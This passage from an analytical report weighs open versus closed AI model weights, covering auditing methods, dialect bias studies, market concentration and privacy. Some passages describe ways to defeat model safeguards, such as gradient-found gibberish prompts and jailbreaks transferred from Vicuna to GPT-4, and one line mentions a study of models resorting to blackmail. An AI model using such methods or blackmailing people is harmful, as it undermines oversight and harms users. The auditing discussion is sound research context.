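In a black-box audit, the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The tester can run a standard set of questions, compare the answers to two prompts that differ in one detail, or look for wording that gets past the safeguards. Such tests can prove that a fault exists but not that the model has none, because nobody can try every possible input. Small changes in wording can also change the results. When a chatbot refuses a request, the tester may not know whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the question or the answer.

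Black-box testing shows how a system will behave in practice, an advantage that CDT did not mention. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such testing as the minimum for any audit, partly for this reason. Someone rejected by an automated hiring system has been affected by the whole system, including its filters and instructions, and an auditor who studies only the weights could miss a fault in those other parts.

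An auditor who has the weights can also calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the output. A black-box tester looking for a prompt that defeats the safeguards has to use trial and error, but an auditor can use gradients to find the most promising changes. The technique works best on images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. For text, software uses gradients to pick out likely word substitutions and then tests them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.

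The weights also let an auditor read a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Casper and colleagues gave the example of an auditor who suspects a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Black-box tests can collect examples of the chatbot treating both alike. With the activations, an auditor can train a simple classifier to identify which kind of user the chatbot is talking to. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not tailor its answers, although a better classifier might succeed. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether abilities the developer tried to suppress come back.

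A downloaded model stays the same. A company can change or retire a model offered through an API at any time, which makes it hard for other researchers to repeat an experiment.

CDT overstated the contrast between open and closed models in two places. It wrote that closed models can be audited only by black-box methods, but OpenAI was already letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API, and CDT discussed research that had used this access. CDT also quoted a list of methods from Casper and colleagues, including evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, as ones that white-box access makes easier, but Casper and colleagues had listed them as black-box methods that compete well with white-box ones.

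CDT's point that open models help people audit closed ones is better supported. Researchers had developed prompts that defeat safeguards using Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama, and had then tried them on GPT-4. Casper and colleagues counted such transferred prompts among the most effective attacks on leading closed models. Attackers can use the same method, which makes it a risk of open weights as well as a benefit.

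### The dialect study

CDT's most detailed example was an experiment in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether language models judge people by dialect when nobody mentions race. Each model completed sentences such as "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be", using tweets written in African American English and in standard American English. One version of the experiment paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, so that only the dialect differed. The other used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is less controlled but closer to real life, since what people write about also varies with dialect.

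The researchers tested 12 models. Ten were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which have published weights, and the other two were OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Hofmann and colleagues took 37 adjectives from older surveys of racial stereotypes and compared how probable each was after the two versions of a tweet. For the paired tweets, an adjective's score was

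score = average over all pairs of log (probability after the African American English tweet ÷ probability after the standard English tweet)

For instance, if a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the first and 1 percent after the second, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English.

GPT-4 associated African American English most with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers named the race instead of using the dialect, GPT-4's top adjectives for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

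The researchers then staged hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent for African American English and 62.1 percent for standard English. For defendants described as guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. GPT-4 chose death less often, but still with a gap, at 10.5 percent against 6.2 percent. The setting is artificial, so these figures are evidence of prejudice in the models but do not predict how a court's software would behave.

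The peer-reviewed version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), describes further tests with Appalachian English and with text containing errors. A general bias against nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained without human feedback. Human feedback made the model's direct statements about Black people much more favorable, but it did not significantly change the stereotypes that dialect triggered. CDT also reported that hidden prejudice grew with model size, but the evidence for this is thinner. The prejudice was stronger in the larger versions of RoBERTa and T5, but it barely varied across the four sizes of GPT-2, and the group of largest models contained only GPT-3.5.

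GPT-4 is missing from some of these analyses because its API gave probabilities for only the five most likely next words or word pieces. The researchers therefore could not rank all 37 adjectives and compare the ranking with surveys of human stereotypes going back to 1933. They also could not test whether GPT-4's choice of occupations followed their prestige, or measure how well it predicted text in each dialect. They left it out of the analysis of model size as well.

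For other tests, the researchers worked around the limit by using the API to restrict GPT-4 to words on their list. They could then see its five most likely adjectives and treat the rest as equally probable. The trials had only two possible answers, and the API returned both. The finding about death sentences, which CDT quoted to NTIA, therefore came from a closed model without access to its weights.

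The researchers ran on GPT-3.5 all the analyses they could not run on GPT-4, although both models were closed. CDT called the gaps in the GPT-4 results an "inherent limitation in testing closed models", but they resulted from how much OpenAI's API returned, which OpenAI could have changed without publishing the model's weights.

A better argument for open weights is that researchers studying a closed model depend on its developer to keep it available. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 used in the study, in January 2024, two months before the paper appeared. Outsiders could no longer repeat that part of the experiment, but they could still download GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

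### Training data and documentation

Hofmann and colleagues suspected that the prejudice came from web text, including parodies of Black speech, but checking this would require examining the training data, not just the weights. Casper and colleagues called access to training data, source code, records of design decisions and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access. It lets an auditor trace a fault to its cause and judge whether the developer acted responsibly.

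CDT's example was LAION, a public dataset of images that developers use to train both open and closed models. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse material in the dataset. CDT argued that this would have been impossible if LAION had not been open. The example strongly supports open data but supports open weights only indirectly. Someone who had only the weights of an image model trained on LAION could not have listed the pictures it was trained on. LAION's openness also helped people scrutinize closed models trained on it without having their weights.

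CDT also cited a review of more than 400 papers on using AI to read medical images of COVID-19 patients. Nearly all the highest-quality papers had relied on open pretrained models, and the reviewers urged medical researchers to work openly. CDT did not say how many of the weaker papers had also used open models, so this finding cannot show that openness made the work better. The review was published in 2021, so it is also weak evidence about the much larger models in NTIA's inquiry.

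### PATTERN and the Pennsylvania score

The civil-rights coalition cited two government tools to show why auditors need access. One is PATTERN, which the federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend and to help decide who can earn credit toward early release. GPB (2022) reported that the Justice Department had put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk categories, even after it corrected an earlier version.

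Gerchick and Buskey (2022), in *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, objected that PATTERN predicts whether someone will be rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years, rather than measuring new crimes. That outcome depends partly on whom the police choose to stop and arrest. They also worked out from the Justice Department's published tables that no man under 26 could reach the "minimum" risk category, because his age alone added 35 points on the general scale. Even with the best possible result on everything else, he would still have 13 points, too many for that category.

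Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the other tool when someone calls to report suspected child neglect. It estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years and converts this to a score from 1 to 20. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes an audit for which the county supplied the weights of several versions, de-identified records with about 800 variables, and three months of data from the tool's use.

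The auditors found that the tool's effects depended on a rule outside the model. The model scored each child, but staff saw one result for the whole household, based largely on its highest-scoring child. Under this rule, the tool would have labeled 33 percent of Black households "high risk", compared with 20 percent of other households.

They also retrained the model without juvenile probation records, which affected 27 percent of reports about Black households and 9 percent of the others. Its accuracy hardly changed. AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not, fell from 0.739 to 0.737.

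| Finding | What the auditors needed |
|---|---|
| PATTERN treats rearrest as a sign of reoffending | The published definition of what it predicts |
| No man under 26 can be "minimum" risk under PATTERN | The published points and cutoffs |
| Allegheny's household rule widens the racial gap | Weights, family records and the rule for combining scores |
| Juvenile probation records add almost no accuracy | Training data and the method for building the model |

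Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* cites an ethics review, done before the tool came into use, that judged it appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. This is a poor defense of using the juvenile probation records, since the tool was almost as accurate without them, though it may be a good reason to use some statistical tool.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its partners wrote that training data, production data, weights and design information had all been "integral" in both the Allegheny and PATTERN cases. This fits Allegheny better, because ACLU staff could make their main criticisms of PATTERN from published reports. The coalition was right that much of the discrimination came from the choice of data and from human judgments built into the design, so the examples support openness in general more than the publication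 of weights in particular.

Both tools are much simpler than foundation models. PATTERN adds up points, and Allegheny's tool is a logistic regression, which multiplies each factor by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. An auditor can look up the weight for a juvenile probation record and see how it affects the score. A large language model has billions of weights, and CDT acknowledged that people cannot read them directly. An auditor therefore learns much less from a language model's weights than from those of Allegheny's tool, and most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data that would help explain the weights. The coalition recognized part of this problem when it told NTIA that published weights would be especially useful with samples of the data.

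The examples are still relevant because employers had begun using language models to evaluate job applicants. But the Allegheny auditors got what they needed by asking the county for it. The county did not have to let the public download the model or publish sensitive family records, which would have been hard to do safely.

### Permission to test closed models

Researchers who must request access can get it only if the organization agrees. CDT cited a March 2024 open letter in which more than 300 researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbor" to protect people who test their systems in good faith. The signatories complained that companies had suspended researchers' accounts and "changed their terms of service to deter some types of evaluation".

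*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal in detail. Leading companies forbade users to elicit most kinds of harmful output, which safety researchers have to do. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal. Under the proposed legal safe harbor, companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed agreed rules for reporting faults. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. To prevent criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualified, or they could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

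Some companies already ran access programs for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues thought them inadequate. The companies chose who could take part, and applicants with connections to their staff seemed to do better. Longpre and colleagues learned that researchers were avoiding sensitive topics from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, so their evidence shows that the problem existed but not how common it was.

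A safe harbor would let more people test closed models without letting them see more of each one. Publishing the weights lets more people test a model and lets them see more of it. A researcher who has a copy has no account to lose and needs nobody's approval to publish an embarrassing result. But this works only for models whose makers choose to publish the weights. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers would rather test systems that millions of people use, and that companies rarely give deep access to those.

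### What vetted access could supply

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors could examine a model almost as fully with its weights on the developer's servers as with published weights, and they did not recommend publication. A research API could run an auditor's calculations, including those that use gradients and activations, and return the results. The auditor could first write the tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Developers could also bring auditors to a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules, like those for financial auditors, could discourage leaks.

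Giving vetted auditors access to a model could serve the purposes the coalition described better than publishing its weights. Auditors could see training data, internal test results and the system that the public uses, none of which comes with a typical open-weight release. The developer could also do this without giving attackers access to dangerous abilities. This weakens the claim that serious auditing requires open weights.

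Casper and colleagues said that designing a flexible, thorough and secure API was still an open research problem, because some results could help someone reconstruct the weights. They suggested a process for settling disputes over what auditors could ask for. Without one, or a law requiring access, the developer could refuse.

Vetted access also does little for research that nobody has planned. CDT noted that students learn by taking models apart, and that a public research program relying on closed models would have to depend on donations from companies or pay them. A graduate student with an unusual idea can try it on an open-weight model the same day. This is the stronger research argument for publishing weights, but it applies to models in general and does not show that researchers need the weights of the most dangerous ones.

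### Access in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who want to study a model's internals now have better material than they did during the inquiry. In August 2025 OpenAI, whose API had hindered the dialect study, published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone with enough computing power can read the models' full probabilities. Outsiders can also repeat the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran before release. However, like the developers of Llama 2 and Mixtral, OpenAI did not publish the training data. The gpt-oss models were also less capable than OpenAI's best closed models, so findings about them may not apply to the closed ones.

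Testing by inputs and outputs remains valuable because it works on every model. In their 2025 blackmail experiment, Lynch, Wright and colleagues could give the closed Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 the same emails and compare what the models did.

For closed models, the European Union has adopted something close to the safe-harbor proposal in its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. Developers can provide access through an API, on their premises or by publishing the weights. They still choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria, so the code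 reduces the favoritism that Longpre and colleagues described without removing it.

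## Market concentration and foreign developers

Vetted access would serve an auditor, but not a small company that wants to build a product on an AI model. Such a company needs a model it can afford, adapt and keep using, and the digital-rights groups told NTIA that published weights met this need.

### From training costs to lock-in

CDT cited two 2023 papers for the view that the market for closed foundation models tends toward concentration, largely because the computing infrastructure for training them is so expensive. The papers were *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, and *Open (For Business)*, by Widder, West and Whittaker, who had warned of "openwashing". The tendency includes vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as the data centers, the model and the products that use it.

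Published weights let a newcomer skip pre-training, the most expensive stage, in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. Garcia and colleagues argued that a company that skips this stage doesn't need a special relationship with a cloud provider to get the computing power for it.

Open weights also make it easier to switch suppliers. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API is locked in, because it cannot take the result to another provider and would have to repeat the work to switch. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model instead, it can run the result on its own machines or with any of many hosts, and move it between them.

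Garcia and colleagues offered a precedent from 1956, when a consent decree settled the government's antitrust suit against the Bell telephone system. The decree required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, free of charge. Innovation rose, mostly among small and young companies that built on Bell's technology.

The footnotes to this passage make the precedent less encouraging. According to one, economists found that compulsory licensing did not work where the dominant firm had other ways to shut out rivals. The decree barred Bell from entering any industry other than telecommunications, according to another, but cloud companies face no such bar on selling AI models. Bell also had to share its patents, whereas an AI developer can stop publishing weights at any time.

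### What CDT could show in March 2024

To show that small teams could adapt models cheaply, CDT cited three chatbots from 2023, all fine-tuned from Meta's Llama.

| Model | Reported training cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | About $300 | Strong against ChatGPT and Google's Bard in preliminary tests |
| Alpaca 7B | Under $600 | Qualitatively similar to GPT-3.5 |
| Koala-13B | About $100 | Better than Alpaca and similar to ChatGPT in preliminary tests |

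These sums leave out what Meta spent on pre-training Llama. Vicuna was also trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so it benefited from OpenAI's spending as well. The quality claims were early and generous. Vicuna's headline figure, 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, was based on GPT-4's judgment. The three models are good evidence that adaptation is cheap, but not that small firms can keep up with the leaders without a large company paying for the base model and giving it away.

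CDT also cited Meta's reports that tens of thousands of entrepreneurs and startups were using Llama 2 by September 2023, and that its Llama models had been downloaded more than 100 million times by December. Google's Gemma models had over a million downloads from Hugging Face in a month. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times. Both companies were already giants, so the counts show how widely their models had spread, not whether new developers were gaining ground. As an example of a new developer, Trivedi and Meysenburg cited Databricks, which announced on the day comments were due that its model had beaten Llama 2 and Mixtral. They called Databricks a startup, but it was a large, well-funded software company.

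The most direct evidence on lock-in came from CDT's interviews with companies that build on foundation models. The companies said that developers of closed models often changed their APIs, model versions or terms of service, which made it harder to honor contracts with clients and keep products stable. They also said that built-in safeguards interfered with stress tests of their own applications. CDT had not yet published this research and did not tell NTIA how many companies it had interviewed, but OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-3.5 version used in the dialect study makes the complaint credible.

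Open-weight models could also serve customers whom large companies neglect. Researchers had used Llama 2 to build models for Southeast Asian languages, and Garcia and colleagues argued that big firms pass over niche markets, even profitable ones, in favor of larger opportunities. This argument holds even if the market stays concentrated, because it requires only one developer to release its model's weights.

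### One model, many rejections

Concentration can also harm people who never buy an AI product. CDT warned of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same system and so exclude the same people. It cited *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues.

In a hypothetical example, ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If the ten programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same program, and it treats the same application the same way each time, they all reject the same 20 percent of qualified applicants, even though the average error rate is unchanged.

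Openness helps with this only if employers end up using models with different flaws. Ten companies that fine-tune the same open-weight model may all share its errors. CDT noted that a base model's bias can persist after others adapt it, though it described the research as mixed. The number of independent base models therefore matters more than whether their weights are public. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted over 100,000 derivatives of one developer's model family, Alibaba's Qwen, on Hugging Face.

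CDT also feared a monoculture in which a handful of companies decide what knowledge and opinions AI systems may express. It compared open models to decentralized social networks, where communities set their own rules. The comparison is partly fair, since anyone with the weights can loosen or tighten a model's limits. But they have to notice those limits first, and the developer's choices about training data are hard to detect when the data are secret.

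### The groups' doubts about their own argument

CDT conceded that a large company can use open source to strengthen its position, citing Google as an example. Android, Google's open-source operating system, runs on 63 percent of the world's phones and has helped hardware makers such as Samsung and Motorola compete with Apple. It has also increased Google's structural power, while Apple and Microsoft, the rivals Google was challenging, remain among the most valuable companies in the world. CDT argued that both would be even more entrenched without Google's challenge. This is probably true, but it describes competition among very large companies and gives little reason to expect small firms to displace them.

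The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its partners were more worried about the computers that run open models. Few companies can afford their own data centers, so most AI firms rent from a handful of cloud providers. Each provider was also developing closed models to sell alongside its hosting. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models, Google had its own, and Amazon was reported to be training one. The providers hosted open models, but no rule required them to. A provider could make a rival's model slower to set up or more expensive to run, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing.

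The portability argument is weaker if cloud providers would rather sell customers something else. Moving a model from one cloud to another helps a customer if the two providers compete for its business, but not much otherwise. Small models that run on a laptop avoid this problem, but the largest models don't. The coalition cited a news report that running Grok-1 took a rack of Nvidia processors costing six figures.

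The coalition's other concern was that a developer might abandon openness after benefiting from outsiders' work. This concern came from a paper by Widder, West and Whittaker, the main source of skepticism in the groups' filings. Trivedi and Meysenburg quoted at length the paper's central claim that only a few large corporations can create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish, so open AI "cannot, alone, meaningfully 'democratize' AI". Open models might increase competition in parts of the supply chain, such as applications, but would struggle to reduce concentration among the suppliers of computing power and specialized chips.

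The same three scholars explained why "openwashing" matters for competition as well as for honesty. The word "open" recalls the free-software movement, which developed when the technology industry was young and much less powerful. A large company that borrows the word can attract outside developers while keeping control of the parts they need. It may also win lighter regulation, which is one reason the coalition opposed a blanket exemption for open systems. The coalition urged extra attention to the cloud companies and praised public programs that would give researchers outside the large firms data and computing power. These remedies fit the problem better than publication alone because they address the scarcity of those resources.

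### The argument about China

Some officials and commentators feared that American open models would help China. CDT accepted that publishing models helps anyone who wants to build AI without relying on a few closed providers, but replied that China already had open models of its own. As evidence, it cited Hugging Face's public leaderboard, filtered to models with more than 35 billion parameters.

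| Country | Models CDT counted | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen, Qwen 1.5, DeepSeek, Yi | 72, 72, 67 and 34 billion |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon | 180 billion |
| France | Mixtral | About 47 billion |
| United States | Llama 2 | 70 billion |

The count includes Yi, which falls below CDT's own threshold. The leaderboard also seems to have missed the American Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters. Correcting both errors leaves two American developers out of six, so most large open models still came from abroad. However, size is a poor guide to quality, and a leaderboard ranking doesn't measure how many people use a model.

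CDT named other foreign models that China could use regardless of what the United States did, including Stable Beluga, from the British company Stability AI. Stable Beluga was a bad example because Stability made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models, so an American restriction on publishing weights could have prevented its development.

CDT concluded that restrictions would slow open development everywhere and give foreign developers a better chance to dominate while American releases were delayed. It added that classified information might change this conclusion. Trivedi and Meysenburg made a similar point about economic advantage and also argued that China's government would not want to rely on American models, because it would fear hidden security flaws and could not control how the models worked. They did not consider whether American companies would be as cautious about Chinese models.

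### American companies and Chinese models

By 2026 much of what CDT had warned about had happened, even without the restrictions it had opposed. According to Luong, most Chinese labs were publishing their weights and charging far less than foreign competitors. Luong described a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption.

American companies also adopted Chinese models. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported that Airbnb had built a customer service agent with Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had released a model called Composer 2 and only later disclosed that it was built on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that DoorDash had authorized several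 families of Chinese models.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) used these three companies as case studies in a joint report released on November 20 after a seven-month investigation. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, found that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving adoption of the Chinese models, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance.

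The chairs wanted to limit the use of Chinese models, so their account of why companies choose these models is good evidence for the groups' competition argument. Anysphere adapted an existing model instead of pre-training one. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee quoted in a statement, the chairs acknowledged that Chinese models offered an alternative to "reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". CDT had made almost the same argument for open models in general.

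The chairs nonetheless expected the new suppliers to create a dependence of their own. They compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They wrote that Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with state support, that new licenses required some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) described the same strategy as giving the weights away and selling the technology around them. In 2024, CDT had attributed a similar strategy to Google.

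The strength of the comparison with Huawei depends on what a company has downloaded. Nobody can recall published weights, so Anysphere keeps its copy of Kimi whatever later licenses require. The risk is losing access to future versions, because a company that stops getting updates will fall behind its rivals. Replacing a model is also easier than replacing radios on thousands of towers, and the chairs estimate that it would take months. Large users of American models already faced similar terms, since Meta's Llama 2 license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

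Jones reported that lawmakers feared American companies were sharing large amounts of data with AI companies in China. This fear confuses calling a Chinese developer's API, which sends the developer data, with running downloaded weights, which need not. The chairs also warned of flaws that ordinary tests might miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found this part of their report vague and thought it applied to any AI system. He noted that DoorDash already treated its models' outputs as untrusted.

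The chairs made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also wanted a national open-weight initiative that would combine public computing power with lawful access to leading American models for training. The digital-rights groups had wanted something close to this initiative, though the chairs' motive was rivalry with China.

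Evidence from 2026 indicates that CDT was right that foreign developers would supply open models whatever the United States did. Its prediction about the effect of American restrictions remains untested, because the foreign lead grew while American companies were free to publish their best models but mostly kept them closed. Restrictions would have left American firms with even fewer domestic alternatives, which somewhat strengthens CDT's argument, but the freedom to publish was clearly not enough to keep American developers ahead.

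### Did openness reduce concentration?

Companies that buy AI now have more choice. Uren reported that in August 2026, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight ones, most of them Chinese. The chairs thought such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models because it omits companies that run them privately. It could also overstate their share because it omits companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

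Most use could also move to open-weight models while most of the revenue stayed with a few closed developers. Uren reported that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. If open-weight models handled 60 percent of tokens and every closed model cost 30 times as much, open-weight models would receive about 5 percent of the spending. If closed models cost ten times as much, the share would be about 13 percent. These calculations are rough, and the first uses the largest price gap Uren reported.

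Customers who want the strongest models still have few developers to choose from. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a broad index of AI ability, against 65 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. Recent changes to the index had slightly hurt the Chinese models. The gap may widen, because the United States had tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, and Zhipu, which publishes its models' weights, had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. This fits Widder, West and Whittaker's point that a developer who gives away a finished model cannot also give away the computing power needed to train the next one.

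The coalition's fear of withdrawal also has some support. Meta, whose Llama models supplied much of CDT's evidence, was reportedly preparing in early 2026 to offer its next generation only through an API. Companies that had built on Llama could keep using the models they had, but would need a different base model to keep up with newer ones.

Cursor shows both the strength and the limits of the competition argument. Anysphere used an open-weight model to build a rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. In August 2026 SpaceX bought the company at a $60 billion valuation, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, and SpaceX develops its own models, Grok.

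## Who answers for harm: privacy, civil rights and liability

A company in Beijing trained the model behind Cursor's Composer 2, a company in San Francisco adapted it, and Cursor's users write software with it for their own customers. If a product built this way harms someone, the victim may not know who trained the model, who changed it, or which of them to sue.

EPIC centered its advice to NTIA on a tradeoff: open models are easier for outsiders to assess, but closed models are easier to assign liability for. The company behind a closed model usually trains it, runs it and keeps the records, so a victim or regulator knows whom to pursue. With an open-weight model, several strangers may have altered it, some of them anonymous or abroad. Garcia and colleagues, who favored openness far more than EPIC did, conceded that relying on a community to develop and oversee a model poses "a significant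 challenge for applying liability".

EPIC told NTIA to weigh how well different actors can oversee AI systems, so its answer depends partly on institutions. A regulator has less need of published weights if it can order a company to let inspectors examine its closed model. Identifying whom to sue and getting evidence are also more closely linked than a trade-off suggests. Knowing whom to sue helps little if no one has assessed the system, because the plaintiff still has to prove that it caused the harm.

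Nor was EPIC hostile to openness. According to OSI, it also told NTIA that widely available weights may foster greater competition.

### Personal data in the training set

EPIC warned NTIA of serious privacy risks in most commercial training data and of common security weaknesses in both open and closed systems. It gave the details in September 2024, in comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, on draft guidance about the misuse of dual-use foundation models.

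EPIC wrote in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) that developers of the most popular AI products scrape the web indiscriminately and buy personal data from brokers. Several had also trained models on what users typed into their products. A company can find and delete one person's record in a database, but it cannot easily remove that person's influence from a trained model. Some language models also reproduce personal data from their training when prompted.

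EPIC described two ways to extract personal information from a model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on with more confidence than similar new text, so unusual confidence suggests that the record was included. If the data came from an HIV clinic, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker already knows some facts about a person and uses the model's outputs to guess a sensitive one.

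EPIC noted that researchers have made many such techniques work against both closed and open models. The techniques are easier to use with the weights, because an attacker can see every probability the model computes and make unlimited attempts without a company watching. EPIC said only that the privacy advantages and disadvantages shift depending on how open a developer makes a model.

Publishing a model's weights also puts the privacy of people whose data went into it at greater risk, but it lets users run the model privately on their own computers. EPIC objected to a suggestion in NIST's draft that some safeguards against misuse might be viable even if they reduced users' privacy. The most obvious such safeguard is monitoring what people ask, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. The ability to monitor use is one of the strongest arguments for keeping models closed, and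 a privacy organization has reason to distrust that argument.

The difference between open and closed models is clearest when a regulator orders a company to delete a model. EPIC mentioned Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases that ended in such orders. In 2021, for example, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app maker, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had built with users' pictures. A company can obey such an order for a closed model, but it can't delete copies of open weights that others have already downloaded.

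### Differential privacy

One partial remedy is differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to a calculation so that the result reveals little about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's record is missing from D′. A randomized procedure M, such as training a model, is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

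and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an attacker begins with even odds that Ana's record was in the training data. With ε = 0.1, nothing the attacker does with the finished model can raise that probability above 52.5 percent. With ε = 1 the ceiling is 73 percent, and with ε = 8 it is 99.97 percent, which is almost no promise at all. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model.

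EPIC summarized research on four places where a developer can add the noise. The loss function in the table is the formula that measures a model's errors during training, and gradients show how to adjust the weights to reduce them.

| Where the noise goes | Against attribute inference | Against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | May help | Less effective |
| Loss function or gradients | Less effective | May help |
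| Finished weights | May help | May help, but the model becomes much less accurate |

By EPIC's own account, adding noise to the weights can resist both attacks, though it greatly reduces accuracy. Its conclusion that noise in any single place would not protect privacy effectively is therefore too strong. Attribute inference is hard to stop partly because an attacker can often guess a fact from general patterns. If a model has learned that heavy smokers often develop lung disease, an attacker can use it to guess that a particular smoker has the disease, even if that person was never in the data. Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against this kind of inference.

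If the developer added the noise during training, the protection survives publication of the weights, because nothing that anyone later computes from a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee. If the developer added noise only to the answers it sent through an API, publishing the weights would remove the protection. Either way, the guarantee usually covers one record, while the web may hold thousands of documents about the same person. It also does not cover data that someone else adds later by fine-tuning.

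### Corrections for bias, and people who undo them

Developers can try to reduce a model's biases by balancing the training data, rewarding fairer answers during training, or filtering the finished system's output. In EPIC's view, openness lets outsiders assess bias better, but it also lets malicious actors study the corrections and then get around or exploit them.

Fine-tuning can undo these corrections, just as it removes other safeguards, but an employer or landlord with no wish to discriminate would gain little by undoing them. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiment points to a more common problem, in which a correction improves what a model states about Black people but leaves its hidden associations in place. Outside assessment is the remedy for that, so for ordinary discrimination the benefit EPIC described probably matters more than the risk of circumvention.

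NIST had left bias out of its draft guidance on misuse, and EPIC argued to the agency that bias was a misuse risk in its own right, for three reasons. Attackers could plant a bias in a model, for instance to change how a financial system handles transactions and so destabilize markets. Bias could also produce false results in safety tests. Finally, EPIC said attackers had exploited "implicit biases" to reconstruct a model's weights and training data.

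The argument about safety tests is the most practical, because a test that wrongly clears a model can hide any kind of danger. The market example is hypothetical. In its claim about reconstruction, EPIC appears to confuse two meanings of "implicit bias". Its source was a NIST survey of attacks on AI systems, and in that technical literature the term means a training method's tendency to settle on some solutions over others, not prejudice.

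EPIC asked NIST to restore coverage of bias to the guidance, to have testers look for privacy weaknesses, and to explain the benefits and limits of openness. Six months after advising NTIA, EPIC still had not taken a side on whether model weights should be openly released.

### One rejected applicant

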